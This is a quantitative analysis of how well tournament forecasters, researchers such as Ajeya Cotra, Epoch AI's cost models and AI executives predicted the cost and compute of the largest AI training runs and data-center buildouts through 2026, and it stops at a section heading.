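The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people. About half were superforecasters, who had forecast short-term questions accurately in earlier tournaments, and the others were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

Participants first made their own forecasts. Superforecasters then discussed theirs online with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, before later stages brought the two groups together. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and the organizers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They also rewarded written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

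Participants forecast how much compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, giving their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles for each date. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reported medians for 2024 of $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. By comparison, the researcher Ajeya Cotra had projected $1 billion for 2025.

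Hadshar also calculated the yearly growth implied by the forecasts for 2024 and 2050. It was 6.4 to 11 percent for superforecasters and 5.7 to 19.5 percent for experts, compared with 34 to 91 percent in a model that Epoch AI published in May 2023. The XPT ranges run from a low to a high growth scenario, based on participants' 5th and 95th percentiles, so they are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 80 percent interval.

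### Scoring the spending forecasts

The institute has scored some of the tournament. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it reported results for 38 of 172 questions, counting each date separately. It described underestimates of AI benchmarks and overestimates of climate technology, but gave no outcome for spending on the largest experiment. The XPT's rules allowed a panel of experts to settle the question if no authoritative source existed. Without an official value, the forecasts can only be checked against several possible outcomes:

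| Possible outcome | Cost | Ratio for superforecasters ($35 million) | Ratio for experts ($60 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, amortized | $40 million | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4, according to Sam Altman | over $100 million | over 2.9 | over 1.7 |
| Metaculus' outcome for 2023 | $178 million | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4.5, at rental prices | $130 million to $1.2 billion | 3.7 to 34 | 2.2 to 20 |

Fortune (2024) reported a figure for GPT-4 from Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who did not specify what it included. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 but must have trained it largely in 2024, so it would count only if the panel used the training date rather than the release date.

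On the narrowest definition of cost, the superforecasters were almost exactly right and the experts were too high. Both groups were too low if cost is measured by rental prices, which are probably closer to what the question meant by money spent. The XPT forecasters still beat a forecast of no change, which would have repeated the $10 million that several teams gave as the current cost and been 4 to 18 times too low.

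The growth forecasts were much worse. xAI released Grok 4, with a training cost of $490 million, in July 2025. At 11 percent a year, the top of the superforecasters' range, a cost of $35 million in 2024 would not reach that level until about 2050. At the experts' highest rate, a cost of $60 million would reach it in late 2036.

These growth rates are averages over 26 years, so the forecasters may have expected a quick rise followed by a long plateau. Some teams did expect a plateau after 2030. But growth of 11 percent a year produces only a 15-fold rise by 2050, which would take about three years at 2.4-fold a year. The experts' highest rate produces a rise of about 100-fold, which would take a little over five years at the same pace. Even that forecast would be correct only if costs stopped growing by about 2030.

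Hadshar put the XPT forecasts into Epoch AI's model of when transformative AI would arrive, defined as AI that raises world output by more than 15 percent in a year. The median date moved from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs and to 2052 with the experts'. Spending growth accounted for more of the difference than any other input. Hadshar cautioned that these dates did not represent the participants' own views, which were more sceptical. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.75 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070.

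### The forecasters' reasons

Each XPT team wrote down the arguments for its forecasts, and Hadshar quotes many of them. One team said the main split was between people who applied "a modest multiplier" to current costs and people who followed Cotra in expecting fast growth up to limits set by company budgets or national wealth.

**Training costs had been flat at around $10 million.** One team wrote that AlphaZero, from 2017, and PaLM, from 2022, had cost about the same. Another noted that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, while the old trend implied $200 million to $1.5 billion, the same range Lyzhov had calculated. It was reasonable to see costs as flat, since Carey had put AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including earlier experiments, and compute in the largest known run grew only 1.3-fold a year between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3.

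But the flat stretch began with an outlier. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.4-fold yearly growth uses a longer series that starts in 2016. It includes GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which nobody in the XPT had seen, so it is fairer to use it to check the forecast than to criticize the forecasters' method. The plateau argument failed almost at once. Participants stopped updating on October 31, 2022, and four and a half months later OpenAI released GPT-4, whose training run had cost at least four times the supposed plateau.

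A team cited an AI Impacts article, apparently Carey's, to argue that continuing the old trend would require $200 billion for a single experiment by 2023 or 2024, beyond the budget of even the largest companies. This was a sound argument against ten-fold yearly growth but gave no reason to expect 10 percent a year, since costs could triple every year from $10 million and stay below $1 billion until late 2026.

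Some teams argued that there was too little data, relying on a 2022 DeepMind paper showing that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. To demonstrate this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. One team concluded that models above about 100 billion parameters would run short of data, that developers would therefore use less compute, and that GPT-4 "will likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla".

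OpenAI has not published GPT-4's number of parameters, but GPT-4 used about 36 times as much training compute as Chinchilla, which took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP at six operations per parameter per token. DeepMind's Chinchilla result concerned how to divide a given amount of compute between a larger model and more text, so it gave no reason to expect total compute to fall. Text had not run out either, as Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 11 times as many tokens as DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

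Training costs rose despite cheaper chips and better algorithms, which forecasters had expected to offset the growth in model size. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told Fortune that compute was growing four-fold a year while efficiency improved only 1.3-fold, so costs roughly tripled each year. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing offset about a fifth of the growth in compute. Better algorithms did not lower costs either, because developers used them to build more capable models. The best example in the forecasters' favor is GPT-5, which probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, but it did not come out until 2025.

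**Companies were cutting budgets.** One team pointed to "serious belt-tightening" at Meta and Google, and another suggested that companies might decide the recent spending had been researchers showing off. Both teams wrote this during a downturn in technology shares, at least a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity companies added each quarter through new AI chips grew roughly six-fold in 2023.

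One team thought that spending might be capped because training runs could not last longer than a few months and only so much computing could happen in parallel. The limit on duration still roughly holds, but developers got around it by using more chips. OpenAI used 10,000 for GPT-3 and, according to leaked details, about 25,000 for GPT-4.

Other forecasters gave the reasons that turned out to matter, writing that AI was only starting to make money, that spending would rise as it created value, and that rich companies were competing to sell it. These arguments were general and included no numbers, while the arguments for low forecasts were supported by recent costs and a DeepMind paper.

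### Why the experts lowered their forecasts

Experts started with much higher spending forecasts than superforecasters and lowered them during the discussions. Superforecasters raised theirs, but by less. This movement toward agreement was unusual for the XPT, where the two groups failed to converge in most categories of risk, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten.

Specific evidence may have persuaded the experts. Someone who expected large increases because AI would be valuable had to answer the point that the most expensive runs had cost about the same for five years. Some arguments for large increases were also easy to dismiss as speculative, such as the suggestion that an economic explosion caused by AI could make any amount of spending possible.

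The experts may also have deferred to the superforecasters because of their proven records. Superforecasters had earned their status on questions that resolve within a year or two, where staying close to the current value usually works well, but that approach works poorly for a quantity that more than doubles every year. The prizes for accuracy may have encouraged this deference by giving experts a reason to move toward a group known for being accurate.

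Few of the "experts" were AI specialists. Hadshar combined AI experts with generalists on existential risk because there were too few AI experts to analyze separately. About a third of those who answered these questions were experts in other fields, and people such as biologists or nuclear analysts had little reason to defend a high first guess.

The tournament's results are not enough to separate these explanations, because everyone went through the same stages and no group of experts kept forecasting without discussion. Whether the discussion hurt accuracy in 2024 also depends on the definition of cost. Lowering the forecasts moved the experts closer to the truth if the true figure was $40 million, but further from it if the figure was $178 million. There is less doubt about 2030, because the low forecasts for that year were below $110 million and xAI had already spent more than four times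 that on Grok 4 by mid-2025.

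## How accurate were models that projected the cost of the largest training run?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion. Grok 4 cost about half that. She also underestimated how much computing a dollar would buy. These errors offset each other, and her model came within 25 percent of Grok 4's estimated compute. Epoch AI's later cost projections were mostly too low. The best came within a factor of two, but extrapolating from the costs of GPT-3 and GPT-4 was slightly more accurate.

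### How a cost model works

A cost model splits the size of the largest run into two parts that a forecaster can study separately:

training compute = spending on the run × FLOP per dollar

Spending depends on budgets and on what companies expect to earn, while FLOP per dollar depends on chip speed, utilization and price. An H100 that runs at 30 percent of its peak and costs $2 an hour delivers about 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar.

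If spending on the largest training run triples every year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing as the year before, the computing used in the largest run grows 4.2-fold a year, because the two growth factors multiply.

### Cotra's forecast for 2025

Cotra built her model to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI. She compared the computation a developer could buy each year with "biological anchors", which are estimates of the computation done by the human brain or by evolution. Only her estimates of what a developer could buy are relevant here.

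Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years, which gives 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025. She chose that doubling time as a compromise between a slow recent trend and a faster historical one. According to Hadshar, who collected the passages behind these inputs, Cotra considered her hardware prices the estimates "most likely to be knowably mistaken" in the report.

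She guessed that the largest unreleased training run of the time had cost $2 million to $8 million. Reaching $1 billion by 2025 would require spending to double about every six months, which matched her understanding of the recent pace. She expected growth to slow sharply after that, to a doubling roughly every two years, with a single run reaching $100 billion in 2040. She based that figure on the reasoning that a large technology company could raise hundreds of billions of dollars from its cash and by borrowing against its market value. She capped spending at 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy.

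Multiplying $1 billion by 4 × 10^17 gives 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

| | Cotra's 2020 inputs for 2025 | With her 2022 price | Grok 4 (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the run | $1 billion | $1 billion | $490 million |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | 3.8 × 10^18 | 1.0 × 10^18 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 |

Spending was half of what Cotra forecast, compute per dollar was 2.6 times the forecast, and total compute was 1.25 times the forecast. The first two errors largely offset each other. If both had pushed compute in the same direction, the compute forecast would have been wrong by a factor of five. Adjusting for inflation makes both errors somewhat larger, because Cotra used 2020 dollars and US prices rose by roughly a quarter in the next five years, but it does not affect the compute forecast.

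The error in Cotra's price is less certain than the error in her spending forecast, because it depends on the doubtful compute estimate for Grok 4. If the run used only the 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP that typical utilization implies, a dollar bought 5 to 9 × 10^17 FLOP. Denain and Wu's assumptions for large runs in 2024 and 2025 give 1.8 to 8.3 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, and Cotra's figure is near the middle of that range. Her price may therefore have been nearly right. In that case, it offset less of the spending error, and her compute forecast was somewhat too high.

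Cotra's figures were for the start of 2025, so the closest match is Grok 3, which xAI released that February. It used 3.2 to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and her forecast of 4 × 10^26 is in the middle of that range.

Cotra's projection was also close for GPT-4. Counting back from $1 billion at one doubling every six months gives about $83 million for March 2023, when GPT-4 was released. At her projected price of 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar for that month, this would buy 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4's rental cost was roughly $80 million, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. However, Cotra's forecast dates are for the end of training, which comes before release. If OpenAI finished training GPT-4 half a year before releasing it, the compute she projected for that date was 2.4 times too low.

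Spending was harder to forecast than the price of compute. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected a dollar to buy about 7 × 10^17 FLOP in 2024, which was a better forecast than Cotra's if the estimate of Grok 4's compute is correct. But they expected the largest training run to cost only $35 million, which at that price would have bought 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a twentieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

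### The 2022 revision

Cotra raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar in her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She had based the 2020 figure on Nvidia's V100 chip, which was about to be replaced, and gave three corrections:

- The newer A100 delivered two to three times as much computing per dollar.
- She had used a rental price of about $1 an hour, but big companies paid two to three times less.
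- She had assumed that runs achieved a third of peak speed, and developers were now reaching perhaps half.

Together these changes multiply the starting figure by 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or 9.4. She kept the 2.5-year doubling time, so the figure for 2025 rises to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. With the original $1 billion, the model then projects 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP. That is 7.5 times Grok 4's compute, a lead of about 15 months if compute grows five-fold a year.

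The revised price was far too optimistic. To deliver that much compute per dollar, an H100 would have to rent for less than $1 an hour and always run at peak speed, but Denain and Wu's price range starts at $1.50. The correction for the A100 was sound. Applied alone, it gives 10^18 FLOP per dollar in 2025, the same as the estimate for Grok 4. The other two corrections went too far. They imply that a large buyer could rent an A100 for about 60 cents an hour and use half its peak speed, but the estimates for GPT-4 correspond to about $1.40 an hour and a third of peak speed.

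Cotra improved one part of her reasoning but made her compute forecast worse, partly because she overcorrected and partly because her old price assumption had offset an overestimate of spending.

### Alexander's verdict

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) judged in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Cotra had been "pretty close" on both willingness to spend and FLOP per dollar. He blamed her late date for transformative AI mostly on her low estimate of algorithmic progress.

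Alexander's evidence is a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who set Epoch AI's figures beside the inputs of a model that Tom Davidson derived from Cotra's. It compares yearly growth rates, not amounts. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected computing, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, with algorithms contributing a factor of 1.3. That implies about 2.8-fold yearly growth in actual computing, compared with 3.6-fold in Epoch AI's figures.

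Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 imply much slower growth. Spending doubles every two years, or grows 1.4-fold a year, and with her price trend the compute of the largest run would grow only 1.9-fold a year. Her $1 billion forecast for 2025 was good, but the growth she expected afterwards will not be "pretty close" unless spending growth slows a great deal. Her path reaches about $6 billion by 2030, while the largest run would cost about $25 billion if costs grew 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4.

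Alexander also notes that Cotra and Davidson did not account for training runs getting longer. This does not affect Cotra's calculation, because her spending figure covers the whole run, however long it lasts. It does matter in a model that starts from the price of buying the chips. Cotra forecast the cost of one run, and final runs are only a small part of what developers spend on computing, so she did not forecast the data center boom, as Alexander suggests she did.

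### Epoch AI's first cost model

In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), Ben Cottier estimated the training cost of 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 with known training compute. He divided each system's compute by the amount that a dollar of hardware would deliver, assuming that chips last two years and run at 35 percent of peak speed. A line fitted to the estimates showed costs growing 3.1-fold a year (0.49 orders of magnitude), but only 1.6-fold a year (0.2 orders of magnitude) for the 25 largest systems since late 2015.

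His most expensive system was Minerva, at $3.27 million. From there he offered several figures for the start of 2025:

| Basis | Forecast | Outcome ratio for Grok 4's $490 million |
|---|---|---|
| Trend of the largest systems | $10 million | 49 |
| Trend of all systems | $60 million | 8 |
| Trend of the largest systems, from a ten times higher start | $130 million | 4 |
| Cottier's own impression | $200 million ($29 million to $800 million) | 2.5 |
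| His view after weighing other people's estimates | $380 million ($55 million to $1.5 billion) | 1.3 |

Grok 4 came out half a year after the forecast date, so the ratios make the forecast look slightly worse than it was. If xAI paid the same price per unit of compute for Grok 3 as for Grok 4, Grok 3 cost $310 million to $450 million, and $380 million is the midpoint.

Cottier's forecasts improved as he relied less on his own data. Their growth rate was fine, and the main fault was the starting cost. He put Google's PaLM at $3.2 million, while three other estimates ran from $9.2 million to $23.1 million. Those used on-demand rental prices, so he applied Google's deepest discount to the highest and got $10.4 million. If costs grow by 0.49 powers of ten a year from PaLM's release, $3.2 million becomes about $130 million by July 2025, and $10.4 million becomes about $410 million.

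But Cottier then blended his two growth rates into one of about 2.5-fold a year, and cut it to 2-fold on his own judgment and to 1.6-fold out of deference to Cotra, who expected spending to slow. He called these adjustments intuitive. Epoch AI estimates that cost instead rose 2.9-fold a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4. Cottier had, however, written that growth would probably speed up for some years once AI had an obvious effect on the economy.

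His unadjusted trend has the most expensive run passing $233 billion, 1 percent of US GDP in 2021, in 2032, and the adjusted trend delays this to 2040. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year from that of Grok 4, the date is again 2032, although nobody can yet know whether spending will keep growing for that long.

### The billion-dollar run

The 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues used the purchase prices of the actual chips, servers and networks instead of the general price trend. Its 2.4-fold growth rate (90 percent interval 2.0 to 2.9) comes from 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by compute when it appeared. Cloud prices gave 2.5-fold growth, so the choice of method hardly affects the result.

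Grok 4 is a real test of this estimate because it came out after the data ended. If costs had grown 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million, the largest run of July 2025 would have cost about $305 million. Grok 4's estimated cost was 1.6 times that, a level the trend would reach a little over six months later. It was also just above the $200 million to $470 million range implied by the estimate's interval. A forecast that costs would stay at GPT-4's level would have been too low by a factor of 12. At cloud prices, the same calculation starts from about $80 million and gives $670 million, which is too high by a factor of 1.4.

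The projected date for a billion-dollar run, the start of 2027, is approximate. Growth of exactly 2.4-fold a year gives November 2026, and the uncertainty interval on the growth rate alone allows dates from March 2026 to late 2027. Cottier and colleagues thought the run might come sooner because their cost estimates were probably too low. Using cloud prices would move the date to the end of 2025.

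No known training run has clearly cost more than $1 billion. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts the highest cost in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, puts the record in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have made the record about 18 times GPT-4's cost. However, the estimated range for GPT-4.5 at rental prices extends to $1.2 billion, and a newer model may have cost that much without its developer disclosing it.

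### Why the growth rate rose from 2.4 to 3.5

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* still gave cost growth of 2.4-fold a year, under a heading that gave a doubling time of eight months, which is equivalent to 2.8-fold a year. By November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard gave 3.5-fold a year.

The dashboard gives no derivation, but the multiplication rule suggests a reason for the change in rate. Dividing the five-fold yearly growth in compute since 2020 by the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in chips since 2023 gives 3.4, close to the new rate. Cottier and colleagues, whose sample began in late 2015 and included AlphaZero, assumed that hardware improved 1.38-fold a year. Multiplying that by the old rate of 2.4 gives 3.3, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of yearly compute growth since 2018 if it counts DeepMind's Go programs. Expensive early projects like these raise the start of the trend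 line and flatten it, and a series that begins in 2020 leaves them out.

Most of the change therefore probably comes from a different sample, not an acceleration in spending. The 2024 paper showed a sign of this, as its growth estimate rose to 3.0-fold when it excluded models trained on Google's TPUs. It made that comparison because TPU costs were uncertain, but excluding those models also removes some of the most expensive early systems.

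Hardware budgets have grown more slowly than either rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. It attributes the gap between this and the 2.4-fold growth in training cost to longer training runs and rising staff costs. Staff costs cannot explain the gap, because the 2.4-fold figure covers only hardware and energy. Longer runs are enough to explain it, since run length grew 1.4-fold a year and 1.9 times 1.4 is 2.7. If runs stop getting longer, as Epoch AI expects around 2027, the cost of the largest run should grow at closer to the same rate as the cost of the machines.

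### Compared with extending GPT-3's cost

A forecaster in mid-2020 could have extrapolated from the cost of GPT-3 instead of using a model, but both the starting cost and the growth rate were uncertain. Cottier estimated GPT-3's cost at $0.7 million with one method and $1.1 million with another, while an estimate from cloud prices was $4.6 million. Applying Sevilla and Roldán's method to data up to June 2020 gives compute growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. With Cotra's price trend, these become cost growth of 2.4-fold and 5.2-fold a year. The table shows the cost that each combination gives for July 2025, when the largest training run cost about $490 million.

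| GPT-3's cost | No change | 2.4-fold a year | 5.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7 million | $0.7 million | $65 million | $3.3 billion |
| $1.1 million | $1.1 million | $100 million | $5.2 billion |
| $4.6 million | $4.6 million | $430 million | $22 billion |

Only one cell is closer to the actual cost than Cotra's $1 billion forecast. It uses a cloud price, which is also the fairest match for Grok 4's rental cost. But it assumes the slower growth rate, and in 2020 there was no strong reason to prefer that rate. The frontier rate was the more natural choice for the largest run.

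Cotra's advantage over trend extrapolation is clearer for compute. Extending GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP at the same two growth rates gives 1.2 × 10^26 and 6.1 × 10^27 for July 2025, four times too low and 12 times too high. Cotra reasoned about budgets and arrived at a rate of spending growth between the two trends. According to Hadshar, she expected several companies to pay "a few hundred million dollars" for a run based on promising research alone. This described 2025 better than her headline figure did.

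A trend drawn from GPT-3 and GPT-4 alone comes closer to the training cost of Grok 4 than Epoch AI's regression on 41 models. In Epoch AI's 2024 paper, the hardware cost of developing a model rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4, or 3.05-fold a year. Extending GPT-4's $40 million training cost at that rate gives $530 million for July 2025, within 10 percent of Grok 4's cost, while the regression gives $305 million. Two points are a poor basis for a trend, and with a single outcome the difference could be luck. But the regression may also have been less accurate because its sample included the Go-era projects.

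## Did AI developers build the training runs and clusters their executives announced?

Executives' best-known predictions about single training runs were all too high, by factors of about two to 200, at least judging by publicly known runs. One company installed almost exactly as many chips as it had targeted. OpenAI and its partners have turned the money they announced in January 2025 into working data centers much more slowly than they suggested.

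The table gives scores for eight statements about the compute used in one training run, the cost of one run, installed chips and money. The time errors are calculated assuming that compute grows five-fold a year and cost grows 3.5-fold.

| Statement | Figure implied | Known outcome | Outcome ratio | Time error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman, September 2023: Inflection's models 100 times larger within 18 months | 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.005 | 3.3 years ahead |
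| Suleyman, September 2023: the industry's models 1,000 times larger within three years | 2.1 × 10^28 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.02 | 2.3 years ahead |
| Dario Amodei, April 2024: models due by early 2025 cost close to $1 billion | $1 billion | $310 million to $450 million (Grok 3) | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.9 years ahead |
| Mark Zuckerberg, mid-2024: Llama 4 needs almost ten times Llama 3's compute | 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.14 | 1.2 years ahead |
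| Amodei, late 2024: a few billion dollars in 2025 | $3 billion | $490 million (Grok 4) | 0.16 | 1.4 years ahead |
| Amodei, late 2024: above $10 billion in 2026 | $10 billion | $490 million (Grok 4) | 0.05 | 2.4 years ahead |
| OpenAI, January 2025: Stargate to deploy $100 billion immediately | $100 billion | about $17 billion of working capacity after 15 months | 0.2 | not comparable |
| xAI, 2026: Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100 equivalents | 1.4 million | 1.5 million | 1.1 | under 0.1 years behind |

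### Compute in a single run

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and later the chatbot start-up Inflection AI. In September 2023 he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Inflection's models would be "100x larger than the current frontier models in the next 18 months". GPT-4 was then the largest known model. Epoch AI lists two later Inflection models at about 10^25 FLOP each, and Inflection said the second used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. Suleyman moved to Microsoft in 2024, before the 18 months were up (Fortune, 2025).

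Even if he had stayed, Inflection could not have paid for the run. At 30 percent utilization, training would have needed about 150,000 H100s operating continuously for all 18 months. H100s cost roughly $30,000 each (Goldman, 2024, *Meta's AI spending spree is just fine with Wall Street*). The chips alone would therefore have cost about $4.5 billion, and Inflection had raised a little over $1 billion.

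Suleyman also said that the industry would train models 1,000 times larger within three years. In the same interview he said that a $10 billion training run was at least five years away, because nobody could spend that much in six months. These predictions are hard to reconcile. A thousand GPT-4 runs would cost about $80 billion at cloud prices. Suleyman expected each generation of chips to deliver two to three times as much computing per dollar, so after two generations the cost would still be $9 billion to $20 billion. The second prediction has held so far, since no known run has clearly cost even $1 billion.

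Zuckerberg's prediction is easier to check because Meta publishes more about its models. He told investors that training Llama 4 would probably take "almost 10x more" compute than Llama 3. Meta had just released Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate for Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, is only 1.4 times that, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer. Zuckerberg's forecast would have been nearly right relative to the next-largest Llama 3 model, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but he was describing a model "already competitive with the most advanced models".

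Meta probably had enough chips for a run of 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take about 165,000 H100s for 90 days at 30 percent utilization. It was reportedly acquiring 600,000 Nvidia chips, but it trained Behemoth on 32,000. Nusca (2025) reported in Fortune that Meta postponed the model after engineers struggled to improve it substantially. Analytics India Magazine, citing the New York Times, reported that Meta finished training Behemoth but held it back because of "poor internal performance". Meta had never publicly committed to a release date, so the delay can't be measured against one.

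### Amodei's billions

In April 2024, according to The Decoder, Amodei said that current models cost about $100 million to train, give or take a factor of two or three, and that models due later that year or early the next were closer to $1 billion. GPT-4.5 may have cost $1 billion, which is near the top of its estimated range, but Grok 3 probably cost less than half that. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's amortized cost gives about $210 million for February 2025, and the same growth from its cloud cost gives about $430 million. Both estimates are closer to Grok 3's cost than Amodei's figure is, although he knew his own company's budget.

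The models Anthropic released were much cheaper. Amodei said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" and that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model to train it. Anthropic never released the larger Claude 3.5 Opus, as The Decoder reported. If Opus was one of the expensive models Amodei had in mind, outsiders can't check what it cost.

Dario Amodei forecast rapidly rising training costs. In an interview quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*, he expected costs of $10 billion or $100 billion in "2025, 2026, maybe 2027". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from late 2024, he put most leading developers at around $1 billion, within a factor of three. He expected a few billion the next year, possibly more than $10 billion in 2026, and ambitions to build $100 billion clusters by 2027. At the Council on Foreign Relations,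 he listed $10 billion among the training costs that "now we're getting to".

In the first of these interviews, the $100 billion was the cost of training a model, but in the second it was the price of a cluster. A 90-day run costs about 8 percent of the hardware's price, so a run on a $10 billion cluster would cost about $800 million. If Amodei's figure for 2026 also meant a cluster, it was reasonable, because Grok 4 cost 0.6 times that $800 million. Colossus 2 almost certainly cost more than $10 billion, since its computing power would cost $45 billion at $30,000 for each H100. But Amodei said his $1 billion figure applied to models that existed or were in training, so his figures more naturally refer to the cost of a run.

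His figures look low compared with companies' yearly spending. Epoch AI cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026.

### Chips installed

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came closest to its plan. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that xAI was aiming to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100 equivalents, and by November it estimated the site's capacity at 1.5 million. This was an easier target than Suleyman's or Amodei's, because it concerned a single site already under construction and looked only months ahead. It still required fast growth, since Colossus 1 and 2 together had about 550,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025.

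Musk's clusters also produced at least one record run, Grok 3. The dataset *Compute-intensive models* estimates its training compute from the time a cluster of 100,000 H100s spent training it. But a cluster's size does not reliably predict the size of its owner's next model. xAI has announced no run larger than Grok 4, and in 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year.

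OpenAI's power capacity also grew, from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Its internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. If that means 12 GW by the end of 2027, capacity would have to grow 2.5-fold a year, slower than the three-fold annual growth in 2024 and 2025.

### Money committed to Stargate

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), published on January 21, described a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States and would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". OpenAI's main partners were the cloud provider Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank.

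That company seems to have done little. In 2025, heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* relayed reports that the joint venture had signed no contracts and that Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank. Wallstreetcn's *A year after the White House press conference* (2026) reported that the venture had no staff and had developed no data centers, and that the partners had fallen out within weeks of the announcement over who would lead it. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources.

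OpenAI and Oracle continued building under the Stargate name. According to the engineer Glenn Lockwood, the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had infrastructure in 2025 for two of eight planned buildings, or about 200 MW and 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Fortune (September 2025) reported that five new sites would bring planned capacity to nearly 7 GW and planned investment to more than $400 billion over three years. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that 0.3 GW was running at Abilene by April 2026 and found active construction at six other sites.

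The September plans imply a cost of about $57 billion per gigawatt, so 0.3 GW represents roughly $17 billion of working equipment. Total spending was higher, because the partners had also paid for work on unfinished sites. The $17 billion is still far below the $100 billion that OpenAI had promised, fifteen months earlier, to start deploying immediately. Whether OpenAI kept that promise depends on what "deploying" means, which could be anything from signing a lease to switching on the chips.

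The four-year deadline has not passed. Epoch AI projects that the seven sites will exceed 9 GW by 2029, which would cost about $510 billion at $57 billion per gigawatt. The original total could turn out nearly right even though the first payment was late and the company that was supposed to make it hardly existed. However, AI Directory reports that the partners cancelled an expansion of the Abilene site from 1.2 to 2.0 GW. The reported reasons include difficult financing talks and changes in OpenAI's forecasts of the capacity it needed.

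Stargate also made up only a small part of OpenAI's computing capacity. Even if all 0.3 GW at Abilene had been running at the end of 2025, five-sixths of OpenAI's capacity would have been elsewhere. An estimate of OpenAI's chips based on Stargate's progress would have been much too low.

### Why the numbers come out high

Executives have financial and political reasons to announce large numbers. Start-ups have to ask investors for money before they train a model, and a bigger planned run justifies a bigger request. The company Suleyman ran had raised more than $1 billion and was building what it called one of the world's largest supercomputers. The Christian Science Monitor's *What is Stargate, the $500 billion Trump-supported AI investment project?* reported that Donald Trump had used similar announcements as evidence that his presidency was helping the economy. SoftBank's chief executive,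 Masayoshi Son, had pledged $50 billion of US investment before Trump's first term and $100 billion in December 2024, a month before Stargate was announced.

Announcing large amounts of compute also helps companies hire. In 2025 Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay and promised that Meta's new superintelligence lab would have "industry-leading levels of compute". SemiAnalysis expected Meta's growth in training compute to rival OpenAI's and said Meta was building up an extremely high number of chips per researcher. Epoch AI thinks the lab probably still had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, partly because Meta also uses its chips to recommend posts and choose ads. Meta could still have had the most compute per researcher if its research staff was small enough.

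These motives don't prove that anyone exaggerated on purpose. Suleyman called the talk of $10 billion runs bad arithmetic, a remark unlikely to impress investors. Much of the error came from an honest mistake about technology. Zuckerberg, Amodei and Suleyman all spoke before the shift to post-training had gone far, and each expected developers to keep enlarging single runs. Some plans slipped even though developers had more chips than before. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had meant to launch GPT-5 by mid-2024, but it came out more than a year later.

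### What executives know

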